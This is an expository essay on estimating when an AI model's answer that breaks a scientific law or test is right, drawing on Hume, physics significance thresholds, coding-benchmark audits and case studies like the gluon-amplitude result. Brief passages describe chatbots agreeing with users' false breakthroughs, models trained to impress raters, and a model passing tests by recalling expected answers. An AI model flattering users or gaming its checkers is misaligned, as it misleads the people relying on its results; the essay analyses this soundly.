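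An output that violates a constraint can't be evidence for relaxing it, because a model that is wrong also produces violations. Further answers from the same model can't be evidence either, for the same reason. Agreement from a second model is weaker evidence than it seems, since two models can share many of the same stable errors, as the test on finance questions showed.

The model can still help to change the law. It can propose an experiment or predict its result, and the measurement is then the evidence. For a theorem or a missing premise, it can offer an argument that people can check for themselves. Levine and Steinhardt's calculation, which showed that a solid can produce sharp diffraction spots without being periodic, would have been just as convincing if a model had supplied it.

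## Estimating the odds that the model is right

An experiment can settle whether an answer that violates a law is true, but a model can produce such answers much faster than people can test them. People therefore have to choose which violations to test, and they can use three numbers to roughly estimate how likely a violation is to be correct.

### The formula

Let $q$ be the share of cases in which the true answer breaks the constraint as written. Let $a$ be the chance that the model gives the true answer in such a case, and assume for now that its wrong answers in these cases obey the constraint. Let $e$ be the chance that the model breaks the constraint when the true answer obeys it.

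Suppose a model answers a million questions, with $q = 0.001$ and $a = 0.9$. The truth breaks the constraint in 1,000 cases, and the model gets 900 of them right. In the other 999,000 cases, every violation is an error. If $e = 0.05$, the model makes 49,950 of these errors, so just under 2% of all violations are correct. If $e = 0.0001$, it makes about 100, and 90% of violations are correct.

In general, correct violations make up a share $qa$ of all cases and false ones a share $(1-q)e$, so

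$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{violation}) = \frac{qa}{qa + (1-q)e}.$$

The table gives this probability for $a = 0.9$.

| How often the truth breaks the constraint ($q$) | $e = 0.05$ | $e = 0.001$ | $e = 0.0001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 67% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 90% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 47% | 90% |
| 1 in a million | 0.002% | 0.09% | 0.9% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.000002% | 0.00009% | 0.0009% |

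A model's skill affects the result mainly through $e$, because $a$ is already close to its maximum of 1. Reducing $e$ from 0.05 to 0.0001 multiplies the odds by 500 in every row. For a rule with one exception in a thousand cases, this makes a violation probably right instead of probably wrong. For a law with one exception in a billion, a violation still has only about one chance in 110,000 of being right. So as models improve, their violations of weak rules become credible long before their violations of strong laws do. When $a$ is near 1 and $q$ is small, a violation is more likely right than wrong only if $e$ is smaller than $q$, meaning that the model wrongly breaks the constraint less often than the constraint is wrong.

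The assumption about the model's other answers matters little when $a$ is high. A model may be right to depart from a law and still give the wrong alternative, as Hall did with his exponent for gravity. If $a = 0.9$ and all the remaining answers are wrong in that way, the 90% in the table falls to 82%. But if $a = 0.1$ and the remaining answers are all wrong in that way, the probability that the model is right cannot exceed 10%, however small $e$ is.

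A violation can also be correct when the law is true, because $q$ includes faults in the data and the program. Suppose the true answer fails the sealed-vessel weighing check once in 1,000 cases, nearly always because of the balance or the program, and that conservation of mass itself fails once in a billion. If a model with $a = 0.9$ and $e = 0.0001$ fails the check, there is a 90% chance that its answer is right and about a one-in-a-million chance that the law is false, so the reviewer should check the balance first.

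### Hume on miracles

David Hume, in *Of Miracles* (1748), considered the same problem with human witnesses in place of a model. He defined a miracle as a violation of the laws of nature, and argued that nobody should believe a report of one unless it would be a greater miracle for the report to be false. If someone told him that a dead man had come back to life, he would ask whether it was more likely that this had happened or that the person was lying or mistaken.

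The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Miracles* derives a version of this maxim from Bayes's theorem. If a witness to a miracle would almost certainly report it, people should believe the report when the miracle's prior probability is higher than the probability of such a report without a miracle. With the letters above, that means $q > e$. Philosophers disagree about whether Hume meant this. Earman (1993), in *Bayes, Hume, and Miracles*, gives the exact condition, which is equivalent to

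$$q > \frac{(1-q)\,e}{a}.$$

He tries it with a prior probability of one in 100 million. He says a Humean could argue that religious witnesses report false miracles far more often than that, since they can deceive themselves and sometimes deceive others.

Earman rejects Hume's stronger claim that testimony can never establish a miracle. As long as $q$ is above zero, good enough testimony can make a miracle more likely than not. If $q$ were exactly zero for events nobody has observed, physicists would have no reason to spend money looking for proton decay.

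The clergyman Richard Price objected in 1768 that people rightly believe many improbable reports. If a newspaper prints the winning number in a lottery with a million tickets, readers are right to believe it, even though that number had a one in a million chance of winning. Price was correct, because a misprint could have produced any of the other numbers and was very unlikely to produce that one. His argument doesn't apply when a model reports a violation of a law, because wrong answers are far more likely than true ones to be violations. If a model miscalculates the weight of a reaction's products, for example, almost any wrong number will violate conservation of mass.

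### How many standard deviations to demand

Particle physicists use a numerical version of Hume's rule. They normally claim a discovery only at five standard deviations, meaning background noise alone would produce an effect at least that large about three times in ten million. Lyons (2013), in *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma*, argues against using a single threshold for every claim and suggests requiring stronger evidence for less plausible ones.

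| Claim | Surprise | Suggested standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Top quarks produced singly | none, since the Standard Model predicts them | 3 |
| Higgs boson | medium | 5 |
| Supersymmetric particles | yes, with many places to look | 7 |
| Neutrinos faster than light | enormous | more than 8 |

Lyons offers these numbers to start a discussion, not as fixed rules. *Statistics for Searches at the LHC* (2013) also says it is natural to require higher significance for highly improbable effects. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) traces the five-standard-deviation rule to a crude allowance for the number of places physicists search.

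The formula shows roughly what such thresholds achieve if random noise is the only possible source of a false violation. In that case, $e$ is the probability that noise alone would produce a deviation at least as large as the one observed. With $q$ at one in a billion and $a = 0.9$, a result at five standard deviations has a 0.3% chance of being right, one at six has about a 48% chance, and one at eight is nearly certain to be right.

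But noise is rarely the only source of error. The OPERA experiment measured neutrinos travelling faster than light, by six standard deviations, because of a loose cable. Lyons notes that if physicists have underestimated their systematic errors by a factor of two, a reported five-standard-deviation effect is really 2.5, and the probability of a false alarm is about 20,000 times higher. He passes on the physicist Bob Cousins's suggestion to calculate how much larger the systematic errors would have to be to bring the result down to the threshold, and then judge whether errors of that size are plausible.

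The discovery thresholds Lyons lists can mislead. He suggests four standard deviations for an anomaly in the muon's magnetism, partly because such experiments measure one quantity, which leaves little chance of finding a fluke by looking in many places. By that standard, the 2021 result of 4.2 standard deviations would have been a discovery, but the predicted value has since changed and now agrees with the measurement.

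A result can also be very improbable under a law and still support the law over its rival. In one of Lyons's examples, the accepted theory predicts 10 events on average and the alternative predicts 100. The experimenters count 31, which is more than five standard deviations above the accepted prediction but still about a hundred million times more probable under the accepted theory than under the alternative. So a reviewer also has to ask whether any rival theory would have predicted the model's answer.

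### Estimating how often the truth breaks the constraint

To estimate $q$, people can run the check on answers they have already confirmed and count how many it rejects. If it rejects none of $n$ answers, $q$ could still be as high as about $3/n$ (at 95% confidence), so 3,000 answers without a rejection don't rule out one exception in a thousand.

This works only if the confirmed answers come from the same conditions as the model's answers. Hume wrote about an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost. Hume thought the prince reasoned soundly, since he had only seen water in a warm climate, but added that people from such a climate can't be sure what water does in a Moscow winter. The prince's experience gave him a good estimate of $q$ in India but little basis for estimating it in Moscow. Confirmed answers are biased in the same way, because people have mostly confirmed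 answers in conditions they know well, where a law is least likely to fail.

The best recent counts of faulty checks come from programming. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from open-source software. The model gets a description of a problem and the unfixed code, and must write a fix that passes hidden tests. The tests are constraints, and three engineers reviewed each problem before it entered the set.

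OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each one. They found that 59.4% (82 problems) had serious flaws, mostly tests that reject correct solutions:

- In 49 problems, the tests demanded a particular way of writing the fix. One set of tests looked for a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a working fix with another name failed.
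- In 26, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. For example, the programmers had once fixed three bugs together, and the tests covered all three, but the description mentioned only one.
- The other seven had miscellaneous problems.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which a model had kept failing and where faulty tests would be more common. At least 16% of the whole set is flawed, which is the share if the other 362 problems are all sound.

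Even if only 16% of problems have flawed tests, a strong model's rejected fixes can be mostly correct. Suppose the tests for the 82 flawed problems reject every fix, and the other tests are always right. If a model writes correct fixes for half of all problems, 14% of its rejected fixes are correct. That share rises to 40% for a model that writes correct fixes for 80% of problems, and to 94% for one that does so for 99%.

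Some models also passed tests that should have been nearly impossible to pass. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 such problems. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model recalled in its written reasoning which version of the software had introduced it. Passing a faulty check can therefore suggest that the model has seen the expected answer.

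OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, and later audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the full set), and engineers, with five assigned to each task, judged 249 broken (34.1%).

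Not all of these belong in $q$. For 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers' main complaint was that the tests checked too little, which lets wrong fixes pass. Subtracting those leaves about 25% of tasks. OpenAI has an interest in the result because it builds models that are scored on these benchmarks. But *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an outsider's audit, found a similar share, 15% to 24%, to be unsolvable.

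### Why tests are weaker than laws

A programmer usually writes a test to confirm one change, and few people look at it again. Conservation of energy has survived experiments by thousands of people, some of whom would have become famous by finding an exception. A test can also reject a correct answer because of a convention such as a function's name, while a physical law makes a claim about the world. A failure rate of 16% or 30% for tests is therefore no reason to expect a similar rate for well-tested laws.

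Faults in tests are also mostly independent of one another, whereas a law that fails in one weak decay probably fails in most of them. For such a law, $q$ is more like a degree of belief about each range of conditions than a measured frequency.

The program that encodes a law is more like a test. One person writes it for one purpose, and the audits show that faults can survive review by three experts. For a well-tested law, most of $q$ probably comes from the program and the data.

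### Estimating how often the model breaks it by mistake

Rules without exceptions give the cleanest estimate of $e$, because $q$ is zero and the violation rate equals $e$. For example, Leela's evaluations of symmetric chess positions differ by more than 0.5 in 0.09% of cases.

A rate measured on one constraint can't be assumed to hold for another. If a constraint is tight, like the mass check, nearly every wrong answer breaks it and $e$ is close to the model's overall error rate. If it is loose, most wrong answers pass and $e$ is much smaller. The value of $e$ also depends on the choice of questions, as the genetic algorithm that bred difficult chess positions showed. A model is likely to make more mistakes in unfamiliar conditions, where laws are most likely to fail. If it does, an $e$ measured on textbook problems will be too low for those conditions, and violations outside a law's scope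 will look more credible than they are.

Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate $e$ is below 0.0001 takes about 30,000 test questions with no false violations, and showing that it is below one in a billion takes about three billion. So for the strongest laws, nobody could collect enough test results to make a bare violation credible.

There is also a shortcut that needs no answer key. Let $v$ be the share of all the model's answers that break the constraint. At most a share $q$ of the answers can be correct violations, so

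$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{violation}) \leq \frac{q}{v}.$$

If experts are right that the correct answer breaks a rule once in 1,000 cases ($q$), and the model breaks it once in 20 ($v$), then at most 2% of the model's violations are right. This bound, $q/v$, is useless when $v$ is no larger than $q$, but when the model breaks the rule often, we can apply it without measuring $e$.

### Answers selected because they are striking

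The formula holds only if the violation reached the reviewer without selection. Suppose a user asks the same question 1,000 times and reports only an answer that breaks the law. With $e = 0.0001$ and independent attempts, the chance of at least one false violation is 9.5%. With $q = 0.001$, the reported answer has about a 1% chance of being right, even if the model is certain to find any true exception in that many attempts. A reviewer who thinks it was the first answer would put the chance at 90%.

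Noise produces an effect of four standard deviations only once in about 32,000 tries. But as *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) explains, physicists used to inspect so many graphs that they should have expected several such effects every year by chance. They call this the look-elsewhere effect. Lyons recommends that they decide how to count the places they search before starting the analysis, and state their method when they publish.

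The formula already counts the errors across all the questions a model is asked, so asking many different questions isn't a problem in itself. It becomes a problem when reviewers see only the most dramatic answers. If wrong violations are 20 times as likely as right ones to look dramatic, a 90% chance of being right falls to 31% for the answers they see.

Mossel (2026), in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, makes a similar complaint about published claims of AI discovery. Researchers are less likely to report failed attempts than successful ones, so readers can't tell how many failures there were. He wants researchers to publish the complete log of prompts and responses behind each claimed discovery.

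### Models rewarded for impressing their checkers

Hume observed that people enjoy surprise and wonder, which makes them more willing to believe a miraculous story than a merely unlikely one. Price, despite disagreeing with Hume, thought improbable reports deserve suspicion mainly because they tempt people to deceive.

Training could create a similar pressure in a model. If human raters give higher marks to surprising discoveries, training favours surprising answers, including false ones. That raises $e$ for the answers most likely to attract attention, and a test on routine questions won't detect the increase.

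A polished write-up should not change the estimated odds that the model is right, because a model can defend a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. Polish used to be some evidence that a paper's author had put in serious work, but Data & Society, a research institute in New York, notes that good presentation now takes little effort.

A penalty for violations has the opposite effect. Suppose it reduces $e$ from 0.001 to 0.0001 but also reduces $a$ from 0.9 to 0.3. With $q = 0.001$, the chance that a violation is correct rises from 47% to 75%. The model's remaining violations deserve more attention, but it now reports only 30% of the true exceptions instead of 90%.

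### Several models with the same mistake

Agreement between witnesses may overcome low prior odds. In 1837 the mathematician Charles Babbage answered Hume that enough independent witnesses can make any miracle credible, provided each tells the truth more often than not. The same arithmetic applies to models. Take a law that fails once in a billion cases, and models with $a = 0.9$ and $e = 0.0001$. If two models independently give the same violating answer, that answer has a 7% chance of being right. If a third independently agrees, the chance rises to 99.9%.

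This conclusion depends almost entirely on the models making their errors independently. Suppose a tenth of each model's false violations come from a source that all the models share, such as a mistake in a widely used textbook. Then all of them make the same mistake in one case in 100,000, and adding more models cannot raise the odds that they are right above about 1 in 10,000. Real models do share errors, as they did on the finance questions.

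Physics World describes how easily people can create an error that several models share. In 2024 a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström at the University of Gothenburg invented a disease called bixonimania and described it in online posts and two preprints, one of which included an early statement that the whole paper was made up. Chatbots then described the disease as real. A doctor who asked several chatbots and got the same answer from each would have learned little beyond what was in the hoax papers.

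The philosopher Arif Ahmed argued in 2015 that even witnesses who haven't colluded are never independent enough for Babbage's reply to work. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, he also conceded that a version of the reply survives some dependence, as long as each new witness adds enough evidence. Hume himself could imagine testimony that would convince him. If writers in every language agreed that the whole Earth had been dark for eight days in January 1600, and travellers found the same tradition everywhere, he thought philosophers should accept it and look for the cause. The closest equivalent to independent witnesses would be models with different training data and methods, but most large language models learn from much the same text.

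### False breakthroughs written with chatbots

Since 2025, many people have come to believe that they made a scientific breakthrough with a chatbot's help. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, a guide for them, says that many more people have been fooled than have made real breakthroughs. It gives no count, and nobody seems to have a reliable one.

Amateurs' ideas often challenge the strongest laws. Scientific American's *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper* describes how Alexander Alemi and Paul Ginsparg tested chatbots' responses to doubtful requests about publishing papers. One of the innocent prompts came from an imagined amateur who thought gravity might work differently from what Einstein said. Such a claim starts with a tiny $q$. A chatbot that tends to agree with its user raises $e$, and people are more likely to announce an exciting conclusion than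 a dull one. The formula therefore predicts the low success rate of these claims.

The number of papers has also grown. In *Looks Like it is Happening…*, Columbia University mathematician Peter Woit counted theoretical high-energy physics submissions to the preprint server arXiv. They rose from 780 in December 2024 to 1,192 a year later, and the January figure rose from 659 to 1,137. His counts don't show how many of the papers were written with AI or how many are wrong. According to Semafor's *AI-generated papers flood submissions to scientific journals* (2026), arXiv decided in May 2026 to ban authors for a year if their papers contain invented references or other obvious signs of AI-generated text. This rule would not catch a false paper that had been carefully edited.

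These claims do not give a reliable estimate of a model's $e$. They come from people of very different abilities using different chatbots, usually with no record of how many attempts they made, and the models have improved since the first claims appeared. The same tools have also helped experts. *We are in the era of Science Slop* mentions that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson credited GPT-5 with a student-level insight in one of his proofs, but also predicts that AI will bury many genuine breakthroughs under bad papers. It suggests that mathematicians have adopted AI sooner than physicists partly because a formal proof system can check a proof line by line. A physicist has no such program for checking a chatbot's refutation of a law.

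## Testing a claim that breaks a law

If the odds make a claimed violation worth pursuing, the quickest tests should come first, because rerunning a model takes minutes and a new experiment can take years. The table lists seven tests, roughly from quickest to slowest.

| Test | If the claim is an error | If it is a discovery | How a wrong answer can pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the output | The answer changes when someone rewords or reruns the question | Different methods give the same answer | The methods share a mistake |
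| Recheck data and units | The violation disappears after a correction | It remains | The fault is in something nobody rechecked |
| Find the premise that fails | All the law's premises hold | One premise fails in exactly these conditions | The premise fails, but the law holds anyway |
| Check other, independent laws | The answer breaks several unrelated laws | It breaks only one | The other laws share an assumption, or allow almost anything |
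| Recover the old law | The claim contradicts old measurements | It agrees with the old law wherever people have tested that law | Someone chose a departure too small to have been noticed |
| Test a new prediction | The prediction fails | New data match it and don't match the old law | The old law predicts the same thing |
| Obtain a formal proof | A step fails | Every step passes | The computer checked a different statement |

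### A gluon amplitude that was supposed to be zero

Gluons are the particles that carry the strong force. Physicists calculate the probability of each outcome of a collision from a number called a scattering amplitude. A gluon's helicity is plus or minus, depending on whether it spins with or against its direction of motion. At tree level, the simplest approximation, a textbook argument gives an amplitude of zero when one gluon has minus helicity and all the others have plus. Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues showed in *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (February 2026) that the argument has an exception.

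Press coverage described this as a discovery by AI, but people and models did different parts of the work.

| Contribution | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Suspecting that the amplitudes need not vanish, and knowing where to look | The physicists, building on work from 2004 |
| Calculating the amplitudes for up to six gluons | The physicists, by hand |
| Simplifying those results and conjecturing a formula for any number of gluons | GPT-5.2 Pro |
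| Proving the formula | An internal OpenAI model, in about 12 hours |
| Checking the formula | The physicists, by hand |

According to Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026), three of the physicists, Alfredo Guevara, David Skinner and Andrew Strominger, already doubted that the amplitudes were zero. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, makes the same point in *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) and credits the idea of where to look to papers by Edward Witten and by Radu Roiban, Marcus Spradlin and Anastasia Volovich. So the models found and proved a simple formula for part of the region where the law fails, but they did not discover that it fails.

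### Reproducing the answer and checking its units

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) reports that the internal model came up with the same formula as GPT-5.2 Pro and then proved it. Their agreement is some evidence for the formula, but the internal model was a version of GPT-5.2, and related models can share errors. The physicists' hand calculation is a better reproduction because it used a different method.

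If a question is hard, failing to reproduce an answer is weak evidence that the answer is wrong. The physicists had given Guevara's complicated expressions to ChatGPT the previous spring, and it made no progress. A supervisor who used that older model to check the new formula would have learned nothing about it.

Rechecking data and units can catch mundane mistakes. Cornelio and colleagues mention widely cited papers reporting new catalytic activity that had to be retracted. Other chemists could not reproduce the results because the original researchers had miscalculated the ratios of their reagents. A mundane mistake can also hide a correct result. Alexandru Lupsasca, a physicist who joined OpenAI and co-authored the gluon paper, told the Harvard Gazette that ChatGPT had solved an equation for him in 11 minutes, using an identity from an obscure Norwegian journal of the 1950s, but had put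 a typo in the answer. That answer would have failed a check even though the model had done the hard part correctly.

A units check could also raise a false alarm about the gluon paper. In the usual units, an amplitude for $n$ gluons, including the factor that enforces conservation of momentum, scales as energy to the power $-n$. The paper's main formulas scale as energy to the power $-2$ for every $n$, because its convention gives units to the quantities describing each gluon's polarisation. A footnote converts the result to a convention that gives $-n$. A program that checked units without knowing the paper's convention would report a violation for every number of gluons until the program was corrected.

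### The choice that is not always available

The textbook argument for zero depends on how physicists describe the gluons. Each gluon has a polarisation vector, which describes the orientation of its field, and the amplitude is a sum of terms that contain every gluon's polarisation vector once. The argument has three steps:

1. In each term, every polarisation vector has to multiply either another polarisation vector or a momentum.
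2. Polarisation vectors depend on an arbitrary reference, and the choice of reference can't change the amplitude. With one particular choice, the product of any two polarisation vectors is zero. All $n$ of them must then multiply momenta.
3. A tree-level diagram with $n$ gluons supplies at most $n-2$ momenta. That is too few, so every term is zero.

The premise that fails is in the second step. To see why, take two gluons $i$ and $j$ with momenta $p_i$ and $p_j$. Physicists split each momentum into two parts, and combine the parts of a pair of gluons into two numbers, $\langle ij\rangle$ and $[ij]$, which satisfy

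$$(p_i + p_j)^2 = \langle ij\rangle [ij].$$

If gluon 1 is the one with minus helicity, the convenient reference is the first part of its momentum. The polarisation vector of every other gluon $a$ then has $\langle 1a\rangle$ in its denominator. When $\langle 1a\rangle = 0$, this choice requires dividing by zero, so the argument fails.

In ordinary spacetime, with real momenta, $\langle ij\rangle$ is zero only when $[ij]$ is also zero and the two gluons move in the same direction. Guevara and colleagues therefore worked in Klein space, a mathematical spacetime with two dimensions of time and two of space. There the two numbers are independent, so $\langle ij\rangle$ can be zero for every pair of gluons while $[ij]$ is not. They call such momenta half-collinear.

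In the abstract, the authors state that the result also holds for complex momenta, which physicists often use in such calculations. In a footnote, they say only that they believe this. So the result is established only for Klein space, and nobody has shown that gluons in a particle collider behave differently from the textbook prediction.

A failed premise removes the reason for believing that the amplitude is zero, but the amplitude could still be zero for another reason. A wrong answer can be persuasive when it describes a real gap in the argument for a law and treats that gap as evidence that the law is false. Showing that the law fails also takes direct evidence. Shechtman had a diffraction pattern with fivefold symmetry, and the physicists needed to calculate the amplitude.

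They used the Berends–Giele recursion, a standard method that builds amplitudes for many particles from those for fewer and is equivalent to adding up all the Feynman diagrams. It gave nonzero results. With six gluons the expression already had 32 terms. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified the expressions for a special region, in which one gluon comes in and decays into all the others, and guessed the general pattern:

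$$A_{1\cdots n} = \frac{1}{2^{n-2}} \prod_{m=2}^{n-1}\left(\mathrm{sg}_{m,m+1} + \mathrm{sg}_{1,2\cdots m}\right).$$

Here $A$ is the amplitude without its standard factors, $\mathrm{sg}_{ij}$ is the sign of $[ij]$, either +1 or −1, and $\mathrm{sg}_{1,2\cdots m}$ is the sign for gluon 1 paired with the sum of gluons 2 to $m$. Each bracket divided by 2 is −1, 0 or 1, so the product is too. Outside the decay region, the amplitudes still require the longer recursion.

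### Which other laws can tell the answers apart

The physicists checked their results against five properties that such amplitudes must have. Four are relations between amplitudes with the gluons in different orders. For example, moving the last gluon to the front must not change the amplitude, and certain sums of reordered amplitudes must equal zero. The physicists point out that nobody could see from the recursion alone that its results would have these properties.

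Those four relations are good at catching algebra mistakes, but they can't show whether the old answer or the new one is right. The old answer, that every amplitude is zero, also satisfies them, because any sum of zeros is zero and changing the order changes nothing. A formula that gave exactly twice the correct amplitude would satisfy them too.

The fifth property, Weinberg's soft theorem, does separate them. It states what happens to an amplitude when the energy of one gluon approaches zero. The result must be the amplitude without that gluon, multiplied by a known factor. With four gluons, the recursion gives

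$$A_{1234} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathrm{sg}_{23}\,\mathrm{sg}_{41} + \mathrm{sg}_{12}\,\mathrm{sg}_{34}\right).$$

As the energy of gluon 4 approaches zero, conservation of momentum makes $\mathrm{sg}_{23}$ equal to $\mathrm{sg}_{12}$, so

$$A_{1234} \to \mathrm{sg}_{12} \times \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathrm{sg}_{34} + \mathrm{sg}_{41}\right).$$

The three-gluon amplitude, which physicists already knew to be nonzero, is $\mathrm{sg}_{12}$, and the rest is the factor the theorem requires. So the four-gluon amplitude can't be zero when $\mathrm{sg}_{34}$ and $\mathrm{sg}_{41}$ have the same sign. Extending the textbook answer to half-collinear momenta contradicts a known amplitude and a well-established theorem.

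The soft theorem tests only cases where one gluon has almost no energy, so a formula could pass it and be wrong elsewhere. The agreement with the recursion is stronger evidence because the recursion covers all cases. But all these checks rely on the standard theory of gluons, so they would not reveal a fault in it.

Other checks can have the same weakness. Abueidda and colleagues compared two substitutes for a simulation of a stationary elastic object. Both passed every physical check, so the checks gave no reason to prefer one over the other.

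### Recovering the old law

A new law has to agree with the old one wherever people have tested the old one. If $x$ describes the conditions and $\varepsilon(x)$ is the precision of the best measurements there, the requirement is

$$|\text{new}(x) - \text{old}(x)| \leq \varepsilon(x) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in the old law's scope}.$$

Relativity meets this requirement. A clock moving at speed $v$ runs slow by a fraction of about $v^2/2c^2$ when $v$ is much smaller than the speed of light, $c$. On an airliner flying at 250 metres per second, that is about 3.5 parts in ten trillion. No clock in Newton's time could have detected it, so his assumption that time passes equally for everyone agreed with every measurement he could have made.

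Failing this test nearly always rules a claim out, because the claim would need another explanation for the careful measurements that contradict it. Passing is easy, because any correction to the old law can be made too small to notice. Hall's change to the exponent in the law of gravity was that small, but it was wrong.

Unusually, the gluon result recovers the old law abruptly rather than gradually. The full amplitude contains delta functions, which are zero everywhere except at a single point but still contribute when physicists integrate over momenta. The amplitude is therefore exactly zero for ordinary momenta, as in the textbook law, and nonzero only when all the momenta are half-collinear.

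Random testing would not have found this exception. Half-collinear momenta are such a small fraction of all possible momenta that a program picking momenta at random would have zero probability of choosing one. Someone had to read the argument for the law and notice where it required a division by zero.

A later paper, *Self-Dual Yang-Mills in AdS$_4$* (2026), recovers both the old and the new result by a different method. It starts from a curved spacetime, in which the amplitudes of flat space appear as a particular singular term. With four gluons, this term vanishes for ordinary momenta, but for half-collinear momenta it equals the amplitude that Guevara and colleagues found.

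### How the exception entered the literature

In August 2026, Noah Miller reviewed the field in *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory*. Miller writes in the main text that tree-level amplitudes with one minus helicity vanish when there are more than three particles, lists them as zero in a table, and refers to their vanishing in a section heading. But Miller adds in a footnote that researchers recently showed that these amplitudes are "not identically zero", and that they exist only on a restricted set of momenta in a spacetime with two time dimensions.

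That is a reasonable way to present the result, since Miller works in ordinary spacetime, where the old statement holds for almost every purpose. But someone who copied only the table into a constraint would leave out the exception, which the source mentions in a footnote. If a model then gave the correct half-collinear amplitude, the program would reject it.

### Predictions that somebody can check

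Nobody can measure a collision in Klein space, because the real world has only one dimension of time. The gluon result can therefore lead to new mathematical predictions but no direct experimental ones.

One such prediction was that gravity should have the same exception. Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026) confirmed this for gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity, in *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero*. According to OpenAI's *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (2026), the physicists gave GPT-5.2 Pro the gluon paper and asked it to construct the gravitational version. The model did so using a theorem about counting trees in a network, and it also drafted the graviton paper. OpenAI says that much of the time between the two results went into checking derivations and writing, rather than forming conjectures.

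The physicists obtained the graviton formula for a decay region in two ways. One used a symmetry of gravity and some assumptions about how smoothly the amplitude varies. The other used recursion and didn't need those assumptions. For five gravitons, the recursion gave an expression of 44 terms that simplified to a product of three factors, matching the first method. This agreement makes an algebra mistake unlikely, but it is less useful as a test of the original loophole, because the graviton calculation relies on the same loophole. Likewise, *$\mathcal{N}=4$ single-minus superamplitudes and dual superconformal symmetry* (2026) extends the gluon formula to a theory with more kinds of particles, but starts from that formula.

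The gluon result may also explain a mismatch that it wasn't designed to address. Self-dual Yang–Mills theory, a simplified version of the theory of gluons, has a rich variety of classical solutions. Physicists expect its tree-level amplitudes to contain the same information as those solutions, yet nearly all of the amplitudes were supposed to be zero. Guevara and colleagues suggest that the new amplitudes could account for the mismatch, but they haven't shown it.

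### Forces in a dusty plasma

In *Physics-tailored machine learning reveals unexpected physics in dusty plasmas* (*PNAS*, 2025), Wentao Yu, Eslam Abdelaleem, Ilya Nemenman and Justin Burton at Emory University studied dusty plasma, a gas of charged particles with tiny grains of dust suspended in it. The grains pick up charge and push and pull on one another. The researchers tracked individual grains in three dimensions and trained a neural network to predict their accelerations.

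The researchers built some physics into the network by having it treat drag from the gas, forces from the surroundings and forces between grains separately. But they didn't require the forces between two grains to be equal and opposite. In a plasma these forces need not balance, because charged atoms stream past the grains and also carry momentum. A network with Newton's third law as a hard constraint on pairs of grains could not have represented unequal forces. Their network explained more than 99% of the variation in acceleration, and the forces it inferred between grains were unequal.

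It also contradicted two common assumptions. The measured charge on a grain grew with its radius, but not in proportion. The assumption that it is proportional comes from a simple theory of isolated spheres, which predicts that every grain reaches the same voltage. The researchers also found that the distance over which the plasma screens the force between grains depends on the grains' size, contrary to the second assumption.

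The assumptions were idealisations rather than fundamental laws, so overturning them required less evidence. The researchers also had a check that did not depend on the accuracy of the predictions. They estimated the mass of each grain once from the drag and once from the forces between grains, and the estimates agreed. A network that had only fitted a flexible curve to the accelerations would have produced consistent masses only by chance.

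However, both estimates came from the same recorded trajectories, so an error in tracking the grains might affect both. A different group could rule that out by repeating the experiment with a different apparatus. Another useful test would be to predict how the charge changes for grains of a size the network never saw, because the old assumption gives a definite and different answer there.

### A geometry conjecture overturned by a model

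In mathematics, a proof can replace an experiment. One of the clearest examples of a model overturning an expected answer began in 1946, when Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of $n$ points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart in a row give $n-1$ pairs, and a square grid gives nearly $2n$. Erdős found grids in which the number of pairs grows faster than any fixed multiple of $n$, but only slightly faster. He conjectured that the maximum number of pairs grows more slowly than $n^{1+\delta}$ for any fixed $\delta > 0$.

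On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved this conjecture. The model constructed an infinite family of arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs for a fixed positive $\delta$. Summarised Essays' *An OpenAI Model Has Disproved a Central Conjecture in Discrete Geometry* (2026) reports that Noga Alon, Tim Gowers, Arul Shankar and Jacob Tsimerman, none of whom work for OpenAI, verified the proof. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that $\delta$ can be 0.014.

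The claim is also consistent with an independent theorem from 1984, which limits the number of pairs to a constant multiple of $n^{4/3}$. The claimed exponent, 1.014, is far below 4/3. So the model contradicted a conjecture that most experts believed, without contradicting any theorem. If it had claimed an exponent of 1.4, mathematicians could have rejected the claim without reading the argument.

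Experts had to test the disproof by reading the proof. Drawing points and counting pairs would not have been a good test, because for a million points $n^{0.014}$ is only about 1.2, a difference that other factors in the count could easily hide. *An AI math breakthrough sparks calls for new guardrails* (Hulick, 2026) reported in June that the result is correct and described mathematicians' concerns about how proofs from models get checked. As of December 2026, the disproof is therefore an established result that people have verified.

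On 26 October, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about the minimum time that computers need for certain logic problems. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* explains that OpenAI released the model's output so that experts could start working out what it means. As of December 2026, this more recent claim is less secure than the Erdős result because it has had no comparable verification, and a few weeks is little time to check a result that affects so much other work.

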